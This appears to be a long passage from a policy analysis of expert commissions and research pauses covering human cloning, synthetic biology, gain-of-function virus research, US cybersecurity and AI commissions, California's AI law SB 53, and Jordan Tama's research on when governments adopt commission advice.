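The National Bioethics Advisory Commission delivered *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) to Clinton on June 9, 105 days after his request. BioCentury's *Winnowing down the focus on cloning* (1997) reports that members added a public meeting on June 7 to discuss and vote on their recommendations. The commission could finish roughly on schedule because it already had members and staff, but it still had to commission papers, read the science and hear from religious thinkers of several traditions, who disagreed with each other.

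The members also disagreed. Some worried that parents would treat a cloned child as a product, or that the child would grow up in the shadow of the person it copied. Others thought people should be free to have children as they chose. The commission therefore looked for what Baptist Press, citing the Washington Post, called "the common ground of safety concerns". The Scottish team had got one living lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and trying this with people would risk miscarriages and badly damaged children. Members could accept that argument whatever they thought of cloning itself, much as the members of Germany's Ethics Commission agreed on leaving nuclear power without agreeing on why.

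The commission concluded that nobody, with public or private money, should try to create a child by cloning at that time. It recommended continuing the funding ban and asked Congress to outlaw such attempts with a law that would expire after three to five years unless renewed. A time limit suited a ban based on safety, because the technique might improve, and members would then have to face the ethical questions they had set aside. They also asked Congress to word the ban narrowly so that scientists could still clone animals, genes and cells.

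Pat Mooney, who led the campaign group RAFI, said the commission had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues", in a statement that RAFI's successor, the ETC Group, has kept online. This is partly unfair, since the report has long chapters on religion and ethics, but Mooney was right that the recommendations depended almost entirely on safety. He also noticed that the proposed law would only stop people from putting a cloned embryo into a woman's womb, so a private laboratory could still make the embryos for research.

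Clinton accepted the report the day he received it, and in *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation* (Clinton, 1997) he proposed a law that largely followed it. The draft in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council required the commission to report again four and a half years after enactment on the science, the ethics and whether to keep the ban. Legislators would then have had new advice shortly before the five-year prohibition expired.

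Congress never passed a ban on cloning people. Early in 1998 a Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, announced that he intended to clone people, and Senate Republicans quickly brought up a bill that would have banned cloning embryos as well. Patient groups and drug companies feared it would hinder research on new treatments, and its supporters got only 42 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. The House passed similar bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate approved neither. In 2002 a new panel, the President's Council on Bioethics, reviewed the options. All members who took a position opposed cloning to produce children, but they split ten to seven on cloning embryos for research.

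Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to forbid the birth of a cloned child, but opponents of embryo research insisted that the law also ban cloned embryos, and supporters of the research refused. The commission had largely avoided the issue of embryo research, which helped it finish in 105 days, but legislators could not. If the commission had addressed it, the report might have taken much longer and ended in a split vote, but it might also have warned Clinton that his narrow bill would face a broader rival.

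The lack of a federal law mattered less than it might have because the funding ban stayed in place, the Food and Drug Administration said in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, and California and other states passed their own bans. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child has been born.

### Synthetic biology

On May 20, 2010, the biologist Craig Venter's team announced that it had made the complete genome of a bacterium from chemicals and used it to take over a cell of a related species. The same day, President Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which he had created the previous November, to report within six months on the benefits and risks of synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts. The 13-member commission, led by Amy Gutmann, the president of the University of Pennsylvania,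 held three public meetings and published its report in mid-December, about a month late.

The commission saw no reason for a moratorium or a new regulator. Venter's team had mostly copied the genome of a known goat pathogen, after years of work that cost about $40 million, so amateurs were unlikely to do the same soon. The members proposed "prudent vigilance", meaning that officials should keep reassessing the risks as the science developed. In 18 recommendations, they asked the White House to coordinate the agencies involved, and the agencies to assess risks before anyone released a synthetic organism into the environment. They also wanted ethics training for engineers and students outside medicine, and an independent organization to check exaggerated claims in the press.

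More than 50 environmental and civic groups condemned the report on the day it came out. They wanted a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms, and thought the commission was leaving the industry to police itself. They could not cite an accident, and neither the White House nor Congress took up their demand.

Little happened afterward. The commission had asked for results on several points within 18 months. The Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, kept a public scorecard on all 18 recommendations, and by the middle of 2012 it showed that the government had finished few, if any, of them. Such a scorecard can miss work that agencies do without announcing it, and a request that officials continue to evaluate something is hard to grade. The commission bears some responsibility for how little happened, because it mostly addressed its requests to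 the government in general and seldom to a particular official with the power to grant them. Berg's committee had made only four requests and had addressed the one for an advisory committee to the director of the NIH.

If the members were right that the danger was not urgent, the delay did little harm, though some of the slower risks grew. By 2010 companies were selling made-to-order DNA by mail, and a malicious customer might use it to build a virus. That October the health department published voluntary guidance on screening orders and customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the latest screening rules still apply only to federally funded science. Extending them to everyone else would take an act of Congress.

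### Making viruses more dangerous

Disputes over risky virus research have produced three pauses. Much of the argument concerns "gain of function". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes are harmless. The worrying experiments make a germ spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade treatment.

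In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that someone might copy it. In January 2012 flu researchers around the world agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the government issued two sets of rules in February 2013, a few weeks after the researchers had resumed work.

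In October 2014, the White House suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. That summer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had disclosed that one of its laboratories might have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax and that another had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers had also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. The suspension affected about 20 projects, though the NIH soon let some resume.

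Officials tied the pause to an expert review and gave the main part of it to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a standing board that advises the government on research that could do harm if misused. The NIH hired a consulting firm to write a long analysis of risks and benefits, and the National Academies held two public meetings. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra scrutiny before funding. The White House issued guidance based on this conclusion in January 2017. The health department adopted a matching policy that December, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, 38 months after it began.

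Under the 2017 policy, a group of officials reviewed any proposal likely to create a germ capable of causing a pandemic, and could recommend changing or refusing it. Few proposals reached them. Critics objected that the department kept the reviewers' names secret and that the agency funding a project decided whether to send it for review. The experts had taken their time and reasonably identified which experiments mattered, but the resulting policy depended on the judgment of funders who had an interest in approving the research.

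The Biden administration widened the rules for risky pathogen studies in 2024, partly because of concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the COVID-19 pandemic began, according to UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, which reprints an article from *Science*. Universities prepared to apply the new rules from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered his staff to replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

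Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere at least until a new policy was ready. It gave the White House science office 120 days to write that policy. No commission was involved. The order told officials to consult each other but didn't require them to consult outside experts.

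The pause took effect quickly. On June 18 the NIH gave the institutions it funds 12 days, until June 30, to find and report any research that fit the definition (Elliott, 2025). The NIH notice, which the University of Maine quoted to its researchers, covered unfunded collaborations as well as grants. Forty projects stopped, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

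The White House had no policy when its 120-day deadline passed on September 2, 2025. That month Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, interviewed Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August. Nickels saw no practical reason for the delay. The order's 90-day deadline for better screening of DNA sales had also passed.

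The new rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), are dated July 20, 2026, ten and a half months after the deadline, and the White House released them eight days later. They cover any disease-causing agent and replace four earlier policies, some of which applied only to listed agents. The government will no longer fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. If a project has the potential to produce such a result but not a substantial risk of doing so, a single independent body must review it before any agency funds it.

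Scientists must decide which description fits their work before they apply. If they fail to recognize and report a banned experiment, they and their universities can lose federal funding for up to five years. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the government would do better to invest in safe facilities and training than to ban research into new treatments. The policy's wording leaves a lot to the reviewers, and an expert board might have narrowed it by working through real experiments one at a time, as the Asilomar participants did.

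The suspended projects were to stay on hold after the rules were published, until each agency had written its own guidance and the review body existed. NIH confirmed this for its grants in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to send guidance to universities, and another gives them 180 days for implementation guidance.

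In 2014 officials tied a pause to an expert review with no deadline, and it lasted more than three years. In 2025 they ordered another pause and set a deadline for new rules, but without an expert review. The rules took 14 and a half months, which was still late, and scientists found them vague. Both delays hurt researchers, while the officials responsible lost nothing. The members of Berg's committee, by contrast, wanted to get back to their own experiments, and they ended most of their pause within seven months.

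Like the 1976 guidelines, the 2026 policy binds only institutions that take federal money. A university that takes any for biology must now report dangerous work it does with private money, while a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government says in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law. Trump's order had asked for a strategy on private research, and for draft legislation to fill any gaps, by early November 2025. In the policy, published eight months later, the government says only that a group of officials will explore the options. The policy also excludes purely computational work, such as designing a virus with software, unless a country or institution on the government's list of concern is involved. The White House science office is to convene another group to monitor what AI makes possible in such work.

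### What prompted action without a disaster

The scientists who were about to do recombinant DNA experiments raised the alarm themselves. They could do this early because the field was small and had no industry to defend it. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was founded in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. Because the warning came from specialists, it was specific enough that other researchers knew exactly which experiments to put off.

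Cloning and synthetic biology each came to a president's attention through a scientific success. Clinton wrote to his commission about two days after Dolly first appeared in the newspapers, and Obama wrote to his on the day of Venter's announcement. Both presidents wanted to show quickly that somebody was thinking about the subject. Such news gets a panel appointed, but attention fades before Congress can pass a law. Richard Seed's plan to clone people briefly revived public alarm in 1998, and senators then used it to argue about embryos.

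The flu experiments of 2011 alarmed specialists, but the government kept paying for such research until after the accidents of 2014. None of those accidents involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, and nobody fell ill. The accidents mattered because they showed that careful laboratories make mistakes, which defenders of the flu work had been asking the public to treat as very unlikely.

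Trump's 2025 order cites COVID-19 as proof of the risk, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree over whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. Without an agreed explanation of the pandemic's origin, officials did not know which experiments to worry about, so they wrote a broad definition and applied it in a hurry. About half of the 40 projects that stopped in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable.

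## How have commissions on cybersecurity and AI performed?

Congress never passed the cloning ban that President Clinton's bioethics commission proposed in 1997, partly because the ban had to get through the Senate as a separate bill. Two later commissions on digital technology avoided this problem by aiming their proposals at the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill that Congress has passed every year since 1961. Legislators attach many measures to it that have little to do with the armed forces, because most other bills fail.

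The defense act that President Trump signed in August 2018 created both the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which studied how to protect the country from cyberattacks.

### AI advice in installments

Cabinet officials and congressional committee leaders chose the AI commission's 15 members. Its mandate, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) called broad, covered the risks of military AI, the ethics of using AI in national security, and ways for defense companies to share training data. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was the vice chairman.

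Eric Schmidt's AI commission published its final report on March 1, 2021, 31 months after the law that created it. Much of its advice would have come too late if it had waited until then, but it published an interim report in November 2019 and batches of recommendations in the spring, July and October of 2020. Congress did not settle the text of that year's defense bill until December, so legislators could draw on all of them.

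The commission's members unanimously approved the July batch of 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*, and sent it to the president and Congress two days later. Lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defense act for 2021, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, which cites the commission's former spokesperson. The 19, about half the number in the July batch alone, included money for civilian AI research, tests of recruits' aptitude for computational thinking, and training for the personnel offices that hire AI specialists.

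After the final report, the commissioners spent six months trying to get more of their proposals into the next defense bill (Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*). One result was a section requiring the Defense Department to report to Congress on the commission's recommendations, including what it was doing about them and how much it was spending on each activity (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*).

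OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 20 months after the final report and more than a year after the commission had dissolved. Its members had written mostly about competition with China, recruiting, and how the military and spy agencies should buy and test AI systems. They had given much less thought to what soon became the main question in AI policy, whether the government should check companies' general-purpose models for dangerous abilities before public release.

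The commission's advice on computer chips lasted better. It wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry, and the Commerce Department limited exports of chips and equipment to China. Chip companies and China specialists had also asked for much of this, so the commission deserves only part of the credit. The commission was also right to work through the yearly defense act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal AI lawmaking since ChatGPT has come through that act.

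### Who advised, and in private

Four of the AI commission's members were executives at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which all sold cloud computing. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were fighting over a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion. Schmidt, the commission's chairman, was a large shareholder in Google's parent company. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and firms connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. It found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule, but the public had not been able to see his financial disclosures.

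These ties cast most doubt on the calls for more federal spending on AI, because members' companies stood to gain from it. The final report asked Congress to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress approved only a small fraction of that. The proposals on hiring and training are easier to trust. A panel without industry members would have had fewer conflicts of interest but would have known less about what the companies were building. Publishing the members' disclosures would have had little downside for the commission.

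The commission also worked in private for more than a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for its records and sued in September 2019. The government argued that open-records law did not apply. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the Freedom of Information Act covered the commission, and the following June that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did too, which meant the members had to follow that Act's rules on openness. They approved the 35 recommendations at an online public meeting the next month. They still delivered the final report on schedule, so they could have worked openly from the start.

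### Legislators who brought their own bills

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission took its name from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies toward the Soviet Union. Its 14 members were four sitting legislators, four senior officials and six people from outside the government. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, co-chaired it. King sat on the Senate committee that writes the defense bill, and Gallagher and a third legislator, James Langevin, sat on its House counterpart.

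The Solarium commission drafted more than 50 legislative proposals itself, while most commissions leave that work to others. The members of Congress who served on it could then introduce the proposals and argue for them in committee. The commission published its main report, with 82 recommendations, on March 11, 2020, as COVID-19 was shutting down the country. By the start of 2021, roughly two dozen of the recommendations had become law, at least in part, through that year's defense act. The best known created the post of national cyber director in the White House to coordinate the agencies. Chris Inglis, a former commissioner, was the first to hold the job.

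The same act told the commission to keep reviewing what became of its recommendations and to report every year. The government body closed in December 2021, but its staff continued the work at a Washington research institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The yearly percentages in Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, convert to these numbers for the original 82:

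| Year | Implemented | Nearly implemented | On track | Little progress or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 36 | 17 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 8 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 14 | 11 |

The share of the Solarium commission's recommendations that had been implemented rose steadily for four years, to 48 percent. A recommendation counts as implemented once Congress has passed it, the president has ordered it, or the government has taken some other definitive step. Jordan Tama, whom McDowall cites, found full adoption rates of about 31 percent for national security commissions that no crisis prompted, and about half for the crisis commissions he found most successful. The Solarium commission's rate was close to the higher figure even though no crisis prompted it, but the comparison is rough because Tama used a different method.

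In 2025 the number fell to 35 percent. Ma and Montgomery blame budget and staff cuts, vacant leadership posts and the turnover that comes with a new president. The White House proposed cutting about a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. In August the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a center that pooled intelligence on cyber threats. The homeland security department abolished the council that had given companies a legal framework for sharing information with the government, and some companies began to share less.

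Congress had repealed hardly any of the laws behind these recommendations, but an agency can lose its experts while its statute stays as the commission wanted. The latest count is from October 2025. By November 20, 2026, the post of national cyber director had since become vacant, according to Rosenzweig (2026) in *Quo iisti CSRB?*. CISA had been without a permanent director since January 2025.

Montgomery was the commission's executive director, so he is assessing his own work. He has some reason to rate it generously and some to raise alarm. The report overstates progress in one place. The commission made 34 more recommendations in later papers, on subjects such as the lessons of the pandemic, bringing the total to 116. Ma and Montgomery write that more than three quarters of these are complete or nearly so, but their own figures, 42 and 37, add up to 79, or 68 percent.

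Credit is also hard to divide between commissions. The AI commission's spokesperson told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns, but the Solarium commission had also asked for such a bureau.

Having legislators on the commission did not help it win approval for proposals that would have taken power from other legislators. The commission asked each house to put cybersecurity under a single committee, but the committees that share the subject have not given it up. Congress has also not revived the Office of Technology Assessment, its own staff of scientific advisers, which it closed in 1995. The office could have given legislators ongoing advice on new technologies without anyone having to appoint a panel.

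### A review board that could only ask

In December 2020, days after both houses passed the defense bill, the public learned that Russian hackers had slipped malicious code into software from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose products many federal agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a standing board modeled loosely on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new board had 15 unpaid members, eight from federal agencies and seven from private organizations. Because it was created by executive order, it had no subpoena power and no budget of its own.

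Biden ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, but the board never reviewed it. The news organization ProPublica reports that the homeland security department thought others had already studied the attack closely, and gave the board a different case. The hackers had also used a flaw in a Microsoft product, which, according to a whistleblower, the company had known about and declined to fix. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that officials avoided the review because it would have exposed the government's own negligence. The department denied that a review would have helped prevent a later attack on Microsoft. Nobody can now establish whether it would have, but a board made up mostly of officials, whose cases officials choose, will always invite suspicions like Wyden's.

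The Cyber Safety Review Board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software that records what a computer system is doing. Programmers had built Log4j into thousands of other products, often without their customers knowing. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, which let attackers take control of a system, and somebody made it public before a fix was ready. The board first met on February 25, 2022, and published its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) on July 11. It found that attackers had used the flaw less than experts had feared, but that vulnerable copies would stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours on the problem.

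Biden gave the Cyber Safety Review Board 90 days for its first review, on the Log4j vulnerability, and it took 136. In its report, the board proposed a target of 120 days for later reviews and complained that it had too few staff (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022). Its members, all senior people with other jobs, had filled the gaps in their own time. About 80 organizations helped, but some refused to hand over what the board asked for. The members thought Log4j had been an easy case, since thousands of organizations had the same problem and few feared an investigation. They expected a company that had been the only target of an attack to be less willing to cooperate, and asked Congress for a limited subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security drafted a bill in 2023, but more than a year later it still had no sponsor.

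The Log4j report contained 19 recommendations. Most were practices that security specialists already advised for organizations in general, such as keeping a list of the software they run. A second report, in August 2023, dealt with Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who broke into large companies with simple tricks. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024) lists what followed from the two reports. The strongest item is a set of Federal Communications Commission rules against criminals who persuade a phone company to transfer a victim's number to their own phone. The commission's chairwoman cited the board's advice when the rules passed, although her agency had first proposed them in 2021. The weakest item is a security company's finding that hackers were still attacking Log4j in December 2023, which confirmed the board's prediction but is not evidence that its work changed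 anything.

### The Microsoft review

The third review had far more effect. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. They used a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in 2021 to forge the credentials that identify users to Microsoft's servers. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid extra for a detailed activity log and had written its own alert to monitor that log.

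The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". The homeland security secretary announced the review on August 11, 2023, and the report is dated March 20, 2024, a little over seven months later. The board's members interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. They learned that these competitors used protections that Microsoft lacked, which gave some authority to their finding that the attack was preventable.

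The board also got Microsoft to correct its public account of the hack. In September 2023 the company had published how it believed the hackers had probably got the key. It admitted to the board in November that this account was wrong, but did not correct it until March 12, 2024, after the board's members had repeatedly asked when it would. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

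Microsoft accepted all the board's recommendations, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another goal. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted Biden's order and later joined the board, called this "no small feat" for a body not yet three years old (Greene, 2025, in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). Microsoft was also under other pressure. It had started a security program in November 2023, and two months later it disclosed another break-in, by a different country's hackers. But the board published the first independent account of Microsoft's mistakes, and the company had little reason to write its own.

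The review depended on Microsoft's cooperation. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that it was a mistake to put a company's competitors on a board that was reviewing it, and warned that others might not be so helpful. To avoid such conflicts, three private members had stayed out of the review, including the deputy chair, a Google executive. Recusals protect fairness, but they leave fewer experts for each case in a field with only a handful of large companies. Greene proposed letting the board add temporary voting members with the right expertise and giving it a tightly controlled power to compel cooperation. He thought companies would cooperate more readily if the power existed, so the board would rarely have to use it.

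### Dismissed in the middle of a case

In late 2024 the board began to review an intrusion into at least nine telecommunications companies by Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon. The companies were still trying to get the hackers out with help from CISA, which also housed the board, and they feared that whatever they told CISA would reach the board. Greene, who worked at CISA then, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He has since argued that the board should wait until an incident is over before reviewing it, and should move out of CISA.

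On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, citing the "misuse of resources" in a memo. The dismissals stopped the board's review of Salt Typhoon. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, accused Trump of trying to fill the board with loyalists. The committee's Republican chairman, Mark Green, said the new leadership should be free to decide the board's future, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

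Green had a fair point that a new administration may want its own advisers. But none of the dismissed members had been replaced when four Democratic senators wrote to the department that May, according to *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), a release from Sen. Mark Warner's office. They still had no successors in November 2026, when Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, listed that week's failures. Microsoft's email service had gone down for most of a day, the aviation regulator had grounded flights nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency had also had outages. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem, and the transportation secretary blamed a router. Some people suspected that AI, or the rush to fix flaws that AI had found, had caused the outages, but no independent body could check.

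Trump did not revoke the order that created the board, so the board still formally existed but had no members. Congress could have made members harder to remove by writing the board into law, with fixed terms and its own budget. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a board of that type to investigate attacks by AI agents (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*), and a bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

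### From a veto to a law in California

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and made the developers liable for some of the harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. The same day, he announced that a group of experts would help the state find a better approach.

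The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished in June, less than nine months after the veto. They recommended that the state require more openness from AI companies and suggested ways to do so, but did not endorse any bill. They noted in the final version that evidence of some serious risks, including AI's help with biological weapons, had grown since the draft.

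State Senator Scott Wiener had followed his vetoed bill with a much narrower one, SB 53. In July 2025 he expanded it to include much of what the experts had proposed. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto.

| What the experts proposed | What the law says |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose how they manage safety | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
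| Outsiders should assess the models | Large developers must say how far outsiders were involved, but need not hire any |
| Independent researchers who test models should have legal protection | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers should have protection | Covers employees who work on serious safety risks, but not contractors |
| Companies should report harmful incidents | They must tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
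| The state should not define a risky model by computing power alone, and should update its definitions | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year. A state department must suggest updates annually |

Outside assessment was weakened the most before the bill became law. Wiener's July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The remaining provisions mostly require companies to describe what they already do. A company with a weak safety plan can comply by publishing the plan and following it, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation.

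Still, few expert groups see so much of their advice become law within four months. Newsom had appointed the experts, which made it awkward for him to reject a bill built on their report. Wiener needed a text the governor would sign, and he could infer roughly what that was from the report. Germany's Ethics Commission had served much the same purpose for Chancellor Merkel's party in 2011. The California law may not last. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal bill would override it and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

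### Findings without recommendations

The California experts could draw on the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes research on AI's abilities, its dangers and the methods for reducing them. It notes where experts disagree but gives no policy advice. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support the report in November 2023, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one, with 96 contributing experts, in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, nominated a panel to advise the contributors.

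Because of this limit, countries as different as the United States and China could take part. A government can accept that a model might help someone make a weapon without accepting any particular rule. But no official has to respond to the report, and nobody can count how much of it a government has carried out, the way the Solarium staff do for theirs. The report's influence comes through groups like California's, which turn its findings into proposals for their own jurisdictions.

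Bengio's team also revises its work, while Schmidt's commission had dissolved before ChatGPT appeared. Even a yearly schedule proved too slow. The team finished the first full edition in early December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had far outperformed earlier ones on difficult tests of reasoning and programming. Bengio added a note about o3 at the front before publication. In October and November 2025 the team published two short updates, on what the newest models could do and on ways to make them safer, without waiting for the second edition in February 2026.

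## When do governments follow a commission's advice?

Much of what California's AI experts proposed became law within four months, while the federal government did little with its bioethicists' 2010 report on synthetic biology. To explain such differences, a few researchers have compared dozens of commissions. In the most thorough comparison, Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006 and interviewed 209 people who had served on them, worked for them or handled the same subjects in government.

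In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama counted only temporary, purely advisory bodies that had at least one private citizen as a member and had to finish within four years. He left out the base-closing commissions, whose powers went beyond advice.

### How Tama measured influence

Tama checked whether the government had adopted each commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also asked his interviewees to rate a commission's impact on policy from one to five. Average ratings ranged from 1.33, for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces, to 4.61, for the commission on the September 11 attacks. The median was 2.95.

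*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) contains three scholars' reviews of the study and Tama's reply. One reviewer, Loch Johnson, distrusted the ratings. He had worked for the Aspin-Brown Commission, which examined the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996 and scored 2.78. A commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. Johnson thought Aspin-Brown had achieved more, through dull changes that outsiders rarely notice, such as consolidating satellite surveillance and publishing the total intelligence budget. He also pointed out that some scores rested on as few as two interviews, with a median of six.

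Tama replied that the officials he interviewed would have known about quiet changes and taken them into account. This only partly answers the objection, because two or three people can easily misjudge a commission, and those who served on one have a reason to think it mattered. Johnson had the same reason to defend Aspin-Brown.

Tama counted a commission as influential if the government adopted its advice, even if officials then carried it out badly. Most commissions have dissolved by then and can do little about it. Amy Zegart (2007), another political scientist, applied a stricter test to a dozen studies from the decade before September 2001 that proposed changes to the CIA, the FBI and counterterrorism. Of their 340 recommendations, 268 led to no action. The government fully implemented 35, mostly suggestions to study a problem further.

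Tama thinks the two studies reached different results partly because Zegart's test required implementation and partly because her commissions worked in a decade without a major crisis. Both explanations are plausible. For a dangerous technology, Zegart's test is more useful, because accepting a recommendation doesn't make anyone safer until the government acts on it.

### Crisis, creator and mandate

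*The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011) tested whether commissions have more influence when they respond to a crisis, when the executive branch rather than Congress creates them, and when they have a narrow mandate. Its statistical tests supported all three hypotheses.

Tama defines a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal. Either one makes existing policy unpopular, so legislators want to change something but often can't agree on what. They can settle on a proposal from respected members of both parties, since each side can expect the other to take it seriously. Presidents can appoint a commission faster than Congress can, and tend to choose members who are less divided, so the report is more likely to arrive while people still want change. A narrow mandate makes unanimity easier and offends fewer interest groups.

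The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The adoption rate is about half with a crisis and 31 percent without one, which would mean about four more adopted recommendations for a panel that makes 20. But according to FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), the higher rate is for crisis commissions that the executive branch created, so it combines the effects of a crisis and a presidential appointment. With only 51 commissions and conditions that can overlap, any estimate of each condition's effect would be rough.

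There are also large exceptions. The September 11 commission, which scored highest, had a broad mandate from Congress. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which reported after Tama's period, met none of his three conditions and still did well. Tama accepts that the members' own conduct matters too. More than two thirds of the commissions he studied reported unanimously, and the influential ones usually kept lobbying after they published. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission in its later months, told him that its members hadn't made a big push. William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, blamed another commission's failure on the lack of one big recommendation to get people's attention.

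Tama found no clear evidence that shorter lists of recommendations do better, although Webster's complaint suggests that commissions should make fewer. Journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's proposals, however many it makes. Tama therefore advises commissions to put a few specific proposals in the summary and talk mostly about those.

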